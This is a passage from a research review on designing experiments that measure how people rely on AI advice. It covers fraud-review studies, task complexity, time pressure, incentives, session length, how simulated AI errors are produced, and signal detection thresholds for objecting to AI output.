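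None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. With LIME, analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they did not escalate significantly fewer orders.

The choice of success measure changes which condition looks best. In the second study, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from that of the score alone. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, which is worse than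 in any condition in the table.

Showing the score also saved 28 seconds per order, mostly by reducing escalations, an effect the first study could not have detected because it had no option to escalate. The escalation rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, which at ten minutes per escalation saves about 22 seconds per order.

### What the two fraud studies cannot separate

Amarasinghe and colleagues say their changes led to "drastically different conclusions". This is true of the model's score, which was associated with an 11-point fall in accuracy in the first study and a rise of nearly six points in the second. The conclusions about explanations differed less. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so neither study established that explanations help beyond the score alone.

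The researchers changed the base rate, the available actions and the sample sizes together, so comparing the two studies cannot show which change in design mattered. The new money-based measure cannot explain the reversal, since it also appears in accuracy alone. A simple calculation suggests that the mix of orders cannot explain it either. If half the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed as they were in the second study, accuracy would still have been higher with the score (69%) than with data only (65%) or with explanations (64–65%).

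The analysts therefore seem to have judged orders differently in the second study. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people used to a low rate of fraud may do worse when half the orders are fraudulent. The option to escalate and the practice gained in the first study could also have mattered. With three analysts and 200 orders in some conditions, part of the difference may be chance. Both studies introduced the information in the same fixed sequence, so neither fully separates the effect of the score or the explanations from that of practice.

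A study could separate those two causes by testing fraud rates of 15% and 50%, each with and without escalation. It would need more analysts than this merchant has, because all of its specialists in this kind of fraud had already taken part. Even the second study lacked the regular feedback on mistakes that analysts receive at work, as they told the researchers. That feedback could affect their reliance over time.

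### Measuring a task's complexity

To know how far a result generalises, researchers need a way to compare tasks. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, propose comparing them by complexity. They reviewed 127 articles on AI-assisted decisions and scored the tasks on three dimensions that Robert Wood defined in 1986. Component complexity is the number of pieces of information a person has to consider. Coordinative complexity concerns the steps in the task, and dynamic complexity concerns how much the information or the steps change during it. For example, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from seven facts and a model's prediction involves eight pieces of information. If the person makes a first guess, reads the prediction and then decides, the task has three steps, and nothing changes during it.

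About a third of the tasks Salimzadeh and colleagues examined involved fewer than five pieces of information, and 40% involved five to nine. Dynamic complexity was between 0 and 2 in 95% of tasks, so participants almost always judged a situation that did not change. More than 93% of the tasks with the fewest pieces of information were low-stakes and needed no expertise, while the most complex tasks tended to resemble real problems. Salimzadeh and colleagues also report the share of proxy tasks, but give it as 14% in one place and 25% in another.

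A more complex task could increase overreliance because errors are harder to find. The review cites one experiment in which participants struggled to detect a model's errors when they saw more features of each case, and another in which people and AI together performed worse as the number of features grew. A third experiment compared two levels of complexity and found no effect on performance, which the researchers attributed to learning. A simple task may therefore understate how many errors people accept in complex work, but the evidence is mixed.

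The complexity scores are rough. Salimzadeh and colleagues count every question in a session as a step, so a factory task with 210 separate quality checks scored 420 for coordinative complexity. A hundred unrelated judgements may tire people, but they do not require the same thinking as ten decisions that depend on one another. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, follows Wood more closely by counting the dependencies between steps. Its hardest task had five steps and 16 different pieces of information, and pilot participants typically finished it in about six minutes. Very different tasks can also receive the same score. In the Delft review, a clinical decision about a child and a judgement about the nutrients in a meal had the same component complexity.

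### Drawing the causes behind a decision

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, compare tasks by their causal structure instead. They use causal diagrams to show how the information a model receives, the information only the human has, the decision, the outcome people care about, and the recorded outcome that stands in for it are related. For example, a court may care whether a defendant commits another crime, but its records show only whether police arrested them again.

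In 66 of 72 reviewed experiments, researchers made three simplifying assumptions: the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, the person and the model had the same information, and the decision did not affect the outcome. Real decisions often violate all three. A social worker may learn something from a phone call that never reaches the model, and a student predicted to fail may pass because the school responds by providing a tutor.

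Each assumption can distort a measure of reliance. When people know things the model does not, they have a good reason to override it, and an experiment that gives both the same information removes that reason. When the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one, someone who sensibly rejects the model's advice can appear to rely on it too little. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that separated such justified doubt from an unjustified aversion to algorithms. When decisions affect outcomes, the correct answer may never be known. If an analyst declines an order, the card's owner will have no charge to dispute, so the shop may never learn whether the order was fraudulent.

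To judge whether a result will generalise, Guerdan and colleagues first ask whether decisions affect outcomes in the real setting. They then identify which of the other complications are present there and check whether the experiment shares that structure. In one of their examples, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a photograph with an algorithm's help. A guess does not change the number of jellybeans, the correct count is exactly what the researchers want to know, and the person has little private information. The findings should therefore transfer most readily to similar perceptual judgements, such as estimating forest cover from satellite images, and less readily to a school's decision about which students should get a tutor.

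A shared structure makes generalisation more plausible but does not guarantee it. Guerdan and colleagues deliberately leave people's training, their workflow and how they weigh the evidence out of the diagrams, although all of these affect reliance. They also exclude AI-generated text and work that unfolds over time, so researchers would need to extend the method before applying it to chatbots or agents.

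### Five-minute chats and hours of coding work

The gap between laboratory tasks and real work has grown quickly for AI agents that write software. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by a "50% time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, reported 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the original test tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. A later METR report describes further rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them.

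A time horizon is how long the work would take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs or how long a person needs to review the result. It still shows how little the reviewer's job resembles the task in a typical reliance experiment. The students in the study by Jones and colleagues had five minutes for a two-choice question, so they could think through the whole problem themselves. An engineer with half an hour to review work that would have taken a person five hours cannot redo it, and has to choose which parts to inspect.

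Complexity increases in every sense Wood described. The engineer has more information to consider, an early design choice can affect many later files, and the code may change again while the agent responds to comments. The engineer also has different options, such as accepting one part and rejecting another, requesting a test or sending everything back. Success may depend on whether the software still works months later and whether colleagues can maintain it.

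These differences do not all affect reliance in the same way. Automated tests may expose mistakes that a student using a chat window could not have noticed, while the volume of code can hide mistakes that would be obvious in a short answer. The finding that 61% of students adopted an unreliable chatbot's answer therefore does not provide a useful estimate of how many faulty code changes engineers would approve.

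Long tasks also make good experiments expensive. A comparison group of 20 programmers, each completing an eight-hour task without AI, would need 160 working hours. Researchers can reduce the cost by giving participants an agent's finished work and studying only the review. Participants then still have to decide what to check, but not what to delegate or when to step in.

### What artificial tasks are good for

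One advantage of artificial tasks is that they have a known correct answer, which realistic tasks often lack. Buçinca and colleagues could score every judgement about a meal because they knew its fat content, while a merchant may never learn whether it was right to decline an order. Researchers can also control an artificial task more closely and recruit enough people for it. Buçinca and colleagues could assign people at random to work with or without the AI, but Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could randomise only the orders.

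Some hypotheses can be tested without a realistic task. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that results from proxy tasks reliably predict actual decisions, and the meal experiment, though artificial, provided one. Researchers can also test whether having to predict an AI's answer makes people study its explanation by using meals, jellybeans or anything else that lets them vary the need for attention. Such an experiment can show that a cause can affect reliance, but not how large the effect will be in a hospital, where other causes may strengthen or cancel it.

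Cheap studies can also help researchers decide what to test in expensive ones. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second fraud study, recommend first defining a concrete use with experts in the field, then screening possible explanation methods and testing the most promising with users. In one kind of screening, they train a machine-learning model on exactly the information participants would see. If an explanation does not help that model find the right answer, it probably contains little that could help a person. On the fraud task, the explanations helped neither the model nor the participants in the user study. Chen and Talwalkar warn that this screening cannot replace user studies, because it does not imitate how people decide. In particular, it would not reveal whether people accept a recommendation without reading the explanation.

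A simplified task is most useful when it tests the ability that the real task requires. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, give the example of someone who has to know when an AI is likely to be wrong. A study can come closer to testing this ability by asking whether a given prediction is uncertain. This is no harder to run than asking the person to predict the AI's output, which does not test the ability.

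### Matching a task to its intended use

These studies suggest a short procedure for designing a task or judging someone else's:

1. Describe the intended use, including who decides, what they can check, what they can do and how they will know whether they succeeded.
2. Sample situations from that use, including routine ones, instead of inventing cases or choosing only striking ones.
3. List every important difference between the study and the intended use.
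4. Predict, before collecting data, whether each difference will raise or lower the share of errors people accept.

Suppose a software company wants to know how often its engineers approve faulty code from an AI agent. It could randomly sample the changes that agents proposed over the past three months. A cheaper plan would be to recruit outside programmers and give them short examples written for the study. The table compares that plan with the company's real reviews.

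| Feature | Real reviews | Planned study | Likely effect on accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers can check against | Familiar code and automated tests | Unfamiliar code without tests | Raises them |
| Difficulty | Changes of every size | Short changes only | Lowers them |
| Available actions | Approve, send back or ask a colleague | Approve or reject | Depends on what unsure reviewers choose |
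| Base rate of faulty changes | One in ten | One in two | Lowers them if reviewers become suspicious |
| Success | Working code that others can maintain | Finding planted faults | Lowers them, because reviewers look only for faults |

The predictions in the last column are guesses, but writing them down makes it clear which conclusions the study can support. Here some differences probably raise the number of accepted errors in the study and others lower it, by unknown amounts, so the real rate could be higher or lower than the study's. If every difference were likely to raise the number, the company could treat the study's rate as a probable upper limit on the real one. The company could remove the first difference by having its own engineers review code they know, with the usual tests. Where it cannot remove a difference, it can vary the condition, for example by running the study with and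 without the option to ask a colleague, and measure how much the result changes.

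## Time limits, session length and what checking costs the participant

Even a realistic task can produce unrealistic reliance if checking the AI costs participants more, or gains them less, than it would at work. A simple model shows why. If a check always finds an error when there is one, checking pays when

chance that the AI is wrong × loss from missing the error > cost of the check

If the AI in an online experiment is wrong on 20% of questions and each correct final answer earns 10 cents, checking an answer gains the participant 2 cents on average. If the check takes a minute and the participant could earn $12 an hour on other tasks, it costs them 20 cents in lost earnings. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore skip it. This would be true at any error rate, because a check can never gain them more than 10 cents.

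Suppose the same person reviews orders for the merchant in the fraud studies, where approving a fraudulent $100 order costs about $300. At $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents. If the model wrongly clears one order in 100, each check saves $3 on average, and checking would break even at one error in 600. The same person could therefore reasonably accept unchecked answers in the experiment and check nearly everything at work, with no change in their ability or their trust in AI.

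People's reason to check depends on the loss that they bear or care about. The $300 belongs to the merchant, so an analyst whom nobody holds responsible for missed fraud has less reason to check. A flat payment gives participants no financial reason to check, which leaves only motives such as pride or curiosity. If participants can leave as soon as they finish, a flat payment also rewards speed, because every skipped check raises their hourly pay.

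### Experiments that vary effort and payment

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar model in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In this model, people choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the problem, either by solving it alone or by verifying the AI's answer. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging noticeably easier, which it often does not. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

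In the maze experiments, explanations made no difference to overreliance when the maze was easy, but reduced it when the maze was hard. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. In the experiment that varied payment, which had 114 participants, people accepted fewer of the AI's errors when the reward for a correct answer was higher.

These results support the model, but a maze suits it unusually well because anyone who traces the route can see whether the route is right. Paying people more should help less on tasks where they could check carefully and still miss the error.

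Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task of that harder kind. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as an AI's reading of it. The workers marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half of them, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. Independently, the researchers told half the workers that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

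The bonus had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, at 7.5 pence for the average worker, or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that workers were already doing their best, which fits the kinds of error they missed. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, and a bonus does not teach workers those rules. The model therefore also needs to include the chance that a check finds the error, because a check that is worth making when that chance is 82% may not be worth making when it is 31%.

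When workers had to type a correction, they marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression analysis that adjusted for workers' characteristics found no difference.

The requirement made it more work to report an error, but not to look for one. A worker could study the table, suspect a mistake and still click "correct" to avoid the typing. Engineers may do the same at a company that makes them write a justification before they reject an AI's code. A study that let those engineers reject code with one click would probably understate how many errors they accept at work.

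### Three studies of time pressure

Under a deadline, each minute a participant spends checking one case leaves less time for the next. Three recent studies found that people rely on AI more under time pressure, but their results differ on whether people also accept more of its errors.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest increase. Online participants used written rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Accepting either an inferior or a wrong recommendation counted as overreliance. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half saw two timers. One showed the time left in the session. The other counted down from 60 seconds for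 each alien and turned red at zero, but participants could carry on after that.

When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, it was 36% without timers and 44% with them, a difference Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal.

The rise to 59% may not have left the alien patients worse off. People who saw the advice first spent 76 seconds on each puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them, while their average score fell only from 77% to 74%. They therefore treated nearly twice as many aliens in the same 20 minutes. People without an AI also sped up, but their average score fell from 66% to 51%. Whether the faster strategy was better depends on whether a wrong prescription does more harm than leaving a patient untreated, which the experiment did not establish.

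Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and the rest. People who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, and they answered faster. The other group scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it, but the overreliers did not beat both. The grouping itself explains part of this difference, because accepting fewer of the AI's errors raises a person's score. But the pattern was similar when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers were right 70% of the time if they answered before seeing the advice and 55% if they saw it first. The others did about equally well either way. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely.

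*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a smaller rise in reliance. Its 129 participants viewed pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, they judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated AI that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They reversed their first answer in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view.

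Participants did not accept significantly more of the AI's errors after the shorter view, but the AI made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Hua and colleagues note that people's first answers were worse when they had less time to look, so they disagreed with the AI more often and had more chances to switch. When the AI was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7% of the time if they had felt certain.

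Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one genetic test requires. Experts went from a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) with the countdown, and in the same number without it.

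These mistakes averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied on the AI more in general under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and also found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure.

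Some of the 38 changes from right to wrong may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert's two estimates for the same image, made two weeks apart, will sometimes be on different sides of 25%. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

| Study | Form of time pressure | Change in general reliance | Change in accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Timers that participants could overrun | Not reported separately | 41% to 59% of inferior or wrong advice |
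| Swaroop and colleagues, answer first | The same, with 20 suggested seconds for revising | Not reported separately | 36% to 44%, marginal |
| Hua and colleagues | Photographs vanish after 2 seconds instead of 10 | Reversed answers rise from 14.8% to 17.7% | No significant rise |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown per image | 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 7% of all estimates in both conditions |

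The percentages in the last column have different denominators. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not show that experts resist the AI's errors better than the participants who treated aliens.

The studies also put time limits on different activities. Hua and colleagues restricted how long people could look at the faces before they formed an opinion. Nobody could look again after seeing the AI's verdict, so they couldn't check it against the photographs, however long the viewing time. Swaroop and colleagues left the puzzle on the screen, but their timers discouraged people from checking the advice against it. The stage at which time runs short seems to matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, in which giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently raise reliance,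 and giving them less time to revise it usually lowered reliance. People in a hurry may keep the answer they already have, whether it is their own or the AI's.

### Countdowns and workloads

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists at work do not face a countdown for each image. Their time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with 60 specimens to finish can spend a few seconds on an obvious one and several minutes on a doubtful one. A countdown sets the same limit for both, so it prevents checking on the doubtful specimens, where checking is most valuable.

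Two studies of face matching without AI came closer to a workload. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) used on-screen displays to tell people whether they were on track to meet a time target. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) let people divide their time among the pairs as they liked, provided they finished the block on time. Accuracy dropped at targets of about 4 seconds per pair in the 2017 study, but the point at which it dropped ranged from 8 to 2 seconds in the 2016 study. Testing only one deadline could therefore have made time pressure look either harmless or harmful. Researchers could add AI advice to the same design.

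The length of a deadline should also be based on real work. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, much longer than their own limits of 2 to 10 seconds, although an officer has other things to do in that time. Studies of longer tasks also vary widely, from a 15-minute limit in a CHI 2026 study of logged behaviour to one-hour and four-hour conditions in a coding study of cognitive offloading.

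### Long series of similar tasks

Participants may also stop checking because they are tired or bored. Many experiments ask for 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether this format itself produces overreliance. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of the person described from five options, with a working model's prediction shown above the text. Some participants also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction. Everyone received a €10 voucher, and the most accurate participants could win another €5.

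The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put one wrong prediction in each block, in random order. This let them track overreliance across the series, whereas most studies report only an average. One group did all 50 tasks in a single session. The other did one block at a time, at least an hour apart, and received a link to each block by WhatsApp.

In the single session, overreliance rose by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 11. Participants also agreed more often with the AI when it was right.

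If long sessions cause complacency, short ones should have prevented the rise in overreliance, but the results were unclear. With short sessions, overreliance rose among participants who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not. An analysis of each group's average in each block found more overreliance with short sessions than with a single long one, but a comparison of individual participants found no significant difference. The study had 47 people in four groups, too few to establish whether session length affected overreliance.

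The short sessions may not have been restful either. Participants complained about having to do so many of them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this group took longer on each task because of small phone screens. The rise in the single session may also have other causes. People may come to trust a model that is usually right, which would happen at work too, and they may get faster as they learn the task.

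Even if long series of tasks do increase overreliance, this would be a flaw only in studies of people who consult an AI occasionally. Fraud analysts and passport officers make similar decisions for hours, so a session of five tasks would be unrealistic for them. Placing one error in each block is useful in both cases because it shows whether a study's result depends on when the session ended.

### A few minutes of help and months of use

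Most experiments have the opposite limitation and end before any slow effect of using AI could appear. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for early signs of such an effect in three experiments with 1,222 online participants. People solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and about half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure low persistence.

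| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers with an AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Skipping was most common among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They had done about as well as the others on the pretest, but they chose to use the AI that way, so the comparison does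 not show that asking for answers made them skip more.

The researchers had given the AI the correct solutions, so these experiments measured what happens after people rely on good answers, not overreliance in the usual sense. The group without AI had just practised on the same kind of problem, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect practice that the AI users missed. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so skipping problems did not reduce participants' pay, whereas a student preparing for an exam would have more reason to persist.

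The results support the claim that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help can lower performance immediately afterwards, but they do not show what months of use would do. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or fades with daily use. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. If so, checking an AI would feel harder the more people used it, and overreliance would increase. But people might also learn which skills they need to keep practising. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to use or avoid an AI for months, and test at intervals how well they work unaided and whether they accept the AI's errors.

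### Setting deadlines and payments

No affordable experiment can match the stakes of much professional work. If a check costs a participant 20 cents, reproducing the fraud analyst's break-even point of one error in 600 would require paying $120 for each error caught. Researchers can instead offer bonuses of different sizes and see whether participants accept fewer errors as the bonus grows. If participants still accept many errors when larger bonuses no longer reduce the number, they probably cannot find those errors, and higher stakes at work would not help much either.

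Researchers can vary deadlines in the same way, basing them on observed working times. Suppose a software company times 100 ordinary reviews of AI-written code and finds that the middle half take between 10 and 30 minutes. It could give engineers batches of six reviews and allow one, two or three hours per batch, an average of 10, 20 or 30 minutes per review. The engineers would decide how to divide the time among the reviews, as they do at work. Each engineer should work under only one of these limits, because participants in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues kept up their faster pace after the timers were removed.

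The company should also record how much time each engineer leaves unused. If engineers approve faulty code with half their time left, the deadline probably did not stop them from checking, and a longer one would change little. They may have thought that checking was not worth the effort, or that they had already checked enough. If they run out of time with files still unopened, the same number of missed faults is due more to the deadline than to how they treat the AI's work.

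## Simulated AI errors: how they are made, how often they occur and whether participants believe them

Researchers can count the errors participants accept only if the AI makes some, and many working systems make too few for a short study. If a coding agent gets one change in 50 wrong, an engineer who reviews 20 changes will probably not see a faulty one. Researchers therefore often produce the errors themselves, or show participants more of them than real users would see. These choices affect how easy the errors are to spot and how hard participants look for them.

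### Four sources of wrong answers

Many researchers write the AI's output in advance. Buçinca and colleagues said they simulated an AI in a 2021 study to have "control over the type and prevalence of error" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *The AI that wasn't*, a draft essay on deception in these experiments). A script also lets every participant see the same mistake at the same point. But participants can't ask follow-up questions, and the mistakes come from the researchers' own idea of how an AI fails.

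Researchers can instead collect a real model's output and choose which mistakes to show, as Zhang, Tong and colleagues did when they put one wrong prediction in each block of five biographies. The model really made these mistakes, but the researchers decide how often participants see them. Researchers also can't select mistakes they don't recognise, so the hardest ones to spot may never enter the study.

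A live model told to mislead, like the advisor in the chat experiment by Jones and colleagues, can hold a conversation and adapt its argument to each person. But researchers lose control of the exact wording, and a deliberate argument for a falsehood may sound different from an honest mistake. The model may also refuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well job candidates work with a live AI. When the researchers told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it did not comply in any of five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trap. They now let the model reply normally and use a program to insert errors into its draft.

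Using a live model without altering its output preserves its real errors and real conversation, but researchers cannot control how many errors each participant sees. In one task Peh and colleagues tested, the model left a particular fault in its work in 9 of 10 runs. After they added six facts that made no difference to the candidate's job, the fault appeared in 4 of 10 runs. When they pasted the materials in pieces instead of all at once, it appeared every time. Participants who use the model differently will therefore receive different errors, and the number each person accepts will depend on their skill at prompting as well as at checking. Someone also has to find all the errors afterwards, which may require an expert to read every conversation.

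### How injected errors differ from natural ones

An injected error may be easier or harder to notice than the errors a system makes on its own. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught most confused digits but missed most errors that broke the accounting rules. Researchers who had planted only one kind would have reported a very different level of overreliance. To stay close to real mistakes, Peh and colleagues plant the types that other researchers commonly find in machine-written summaries, such as claims that are not in the source.

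A blatant error may also change how people see the whole system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI lower when it missed someone who was easy to see, and when it missed people in more images of a sequence. These ratings are not measures of reliance, but they suggest that one implausible planted error could make participants wary of all of the AI's later outputs.

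Natural errors tend to cluster on the topics a model handles badly, so a regular user can learn when to doubt it. Users can't learn this when researchers scatter errors at random. Clusters can also affect how people treat correct output. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two imaginary crops needed. People received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out their own for the other, and they could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated less on the easier one, although the AI was still the best predictor there. Errors on the easier crop could increase delegation on the harder one.

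The wording of an answer can also help people judge it. UC Irvine (2025) reports a study in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models but judged it better when answers included phrases expressing uncertainty. Answers scripted in a uniform tone lack these cues. Natural errors can also vary from one attempt to the next. When Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, collected a model's answers about the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the model gave a boar, a crocodile and a wolf on different occasions. Participants who see only one stored answer cannot notice such a contradiction, as a user who asked twice might.

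Participants may also challenge the AI. A script cannot respond, and a model instructed to mislead will usually defend its answer. A model without such instructions may retract the error, defend it or replace it with another. Errors inserted by a program may be the easiest to remove, because the model can correct them. Peh and colleagues gave their model the source documents and drafts that contained errors, and it corrected all the errors in all 15 runs. A participant who asks such a model to check its draft could remove the planted errors without reading the draft, and would score as well as someone who had checked it carefully.

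### The error rate and the threshold for objecting

Even perfectly realistic errors can give misleading results if they occur too often. Signal detection theory explains why: it distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to object.

Suppose that each output leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion. For correct outputs, suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0. For wrong outputs, it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity. At a d′ of 0, wrong outputs feel no different from right ones. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. Objecting to a wrong output is a "hit", and objecting to a correct one is a "false alarm". Researchers can calculate sensitivity from the rates of both:

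d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

An ideal observer, who knows the error rate and the payoffs, chooses the threshold that earns the most on average. This observer objects when the suspicion they feel is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Peh and colleagues give the formula:

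β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

On the suspicion scale, the threshold is at (ln β) ÷ d′ + d′ ÷ 2.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and equal payoffs, the fraction with values and costs equals 1. If 30% of outputs are wrong, β is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and the threshold is 1.31. The curve for wrong outputs is centred on 1.5, slightly above the threshold, so the reviewer catches 57% of errors. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, β rises to 49 and the threshold to 3.34. That is far above most wrong outputs, so the reviewer misses most of them.

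| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Equal | 2.33 | 1.31 | 57% | 9% |
| 2% | Equal | 49 | 3.34 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 20 times | 2.45 | 1.35 | 56% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. When 2% of outputs are wrong and payoffs are equal, the best available policy results in accepting 97% of the errors. Among 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who never objected would make 20 mistakes, and the ideal observer makes almost as many. A study that counts every accepted error as overreliance would report an extreme level of it. But Peh and colleagues define overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and by that definition this reviewer does not overrely.

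The catch rate returns to 56% when missing an error is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Among 1,000 outputs, the reviewer then catches 11 of the 20 errors but also challenges 87 correct outputs. A catch rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the error rate and the stakes. They should report false alarms too, because a participant who challenges every output will catch every error.

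Estimating d′ is difficult when a participant sees only a few errors. Someone who catches all three of three errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

### What people do when targets are rare

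Real reviewers do not know the exact error rate, and their attention may slip when they find nothing for a long time. Most of the evidence about this comes from visual search, in which people look for objects or signs of disease in images. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained a target, but 30% when only 1% did.

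Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not report recognising any of the test cases. Because the researchers added the mammograms slowly, cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

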